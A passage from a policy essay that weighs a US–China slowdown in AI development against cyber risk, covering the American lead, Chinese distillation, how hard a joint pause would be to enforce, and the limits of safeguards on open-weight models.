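Critics of a slowdown fear that China would catch up. If the American lead in cyber capability is six to seven months, one delay of 60 to 90 days could erase about 30% to 50% of it, and repeated delays could eliminate it. This assumes that Chinese laboratories would not slow down too. If they depend on distilling American models as heavily as the US government says, an American delay would also slow them.

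Bessent told CNBC that the American lead in AI is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported. But that lead does not ensure that small utilities install security fixes. Trump rejected global AI regulation on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

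Other critics doubt that anyone could enforce a joint slowdown. Large training runs would be easier to inspect than approval steps in military software, because they need big data centres and thousands of advanced chips. But governments would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most valuable facilities, and a laboratory could claim it was using the chips to serve ordinary customers.

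A limit on new training would also not affect the open-weight models that attackers have already downloaded. Just Security suggests that the United States and China each strengthen safeguards on their own models. Parallel safeguards would be easier to agree on than a pause, but users could remove them from open-weight models.
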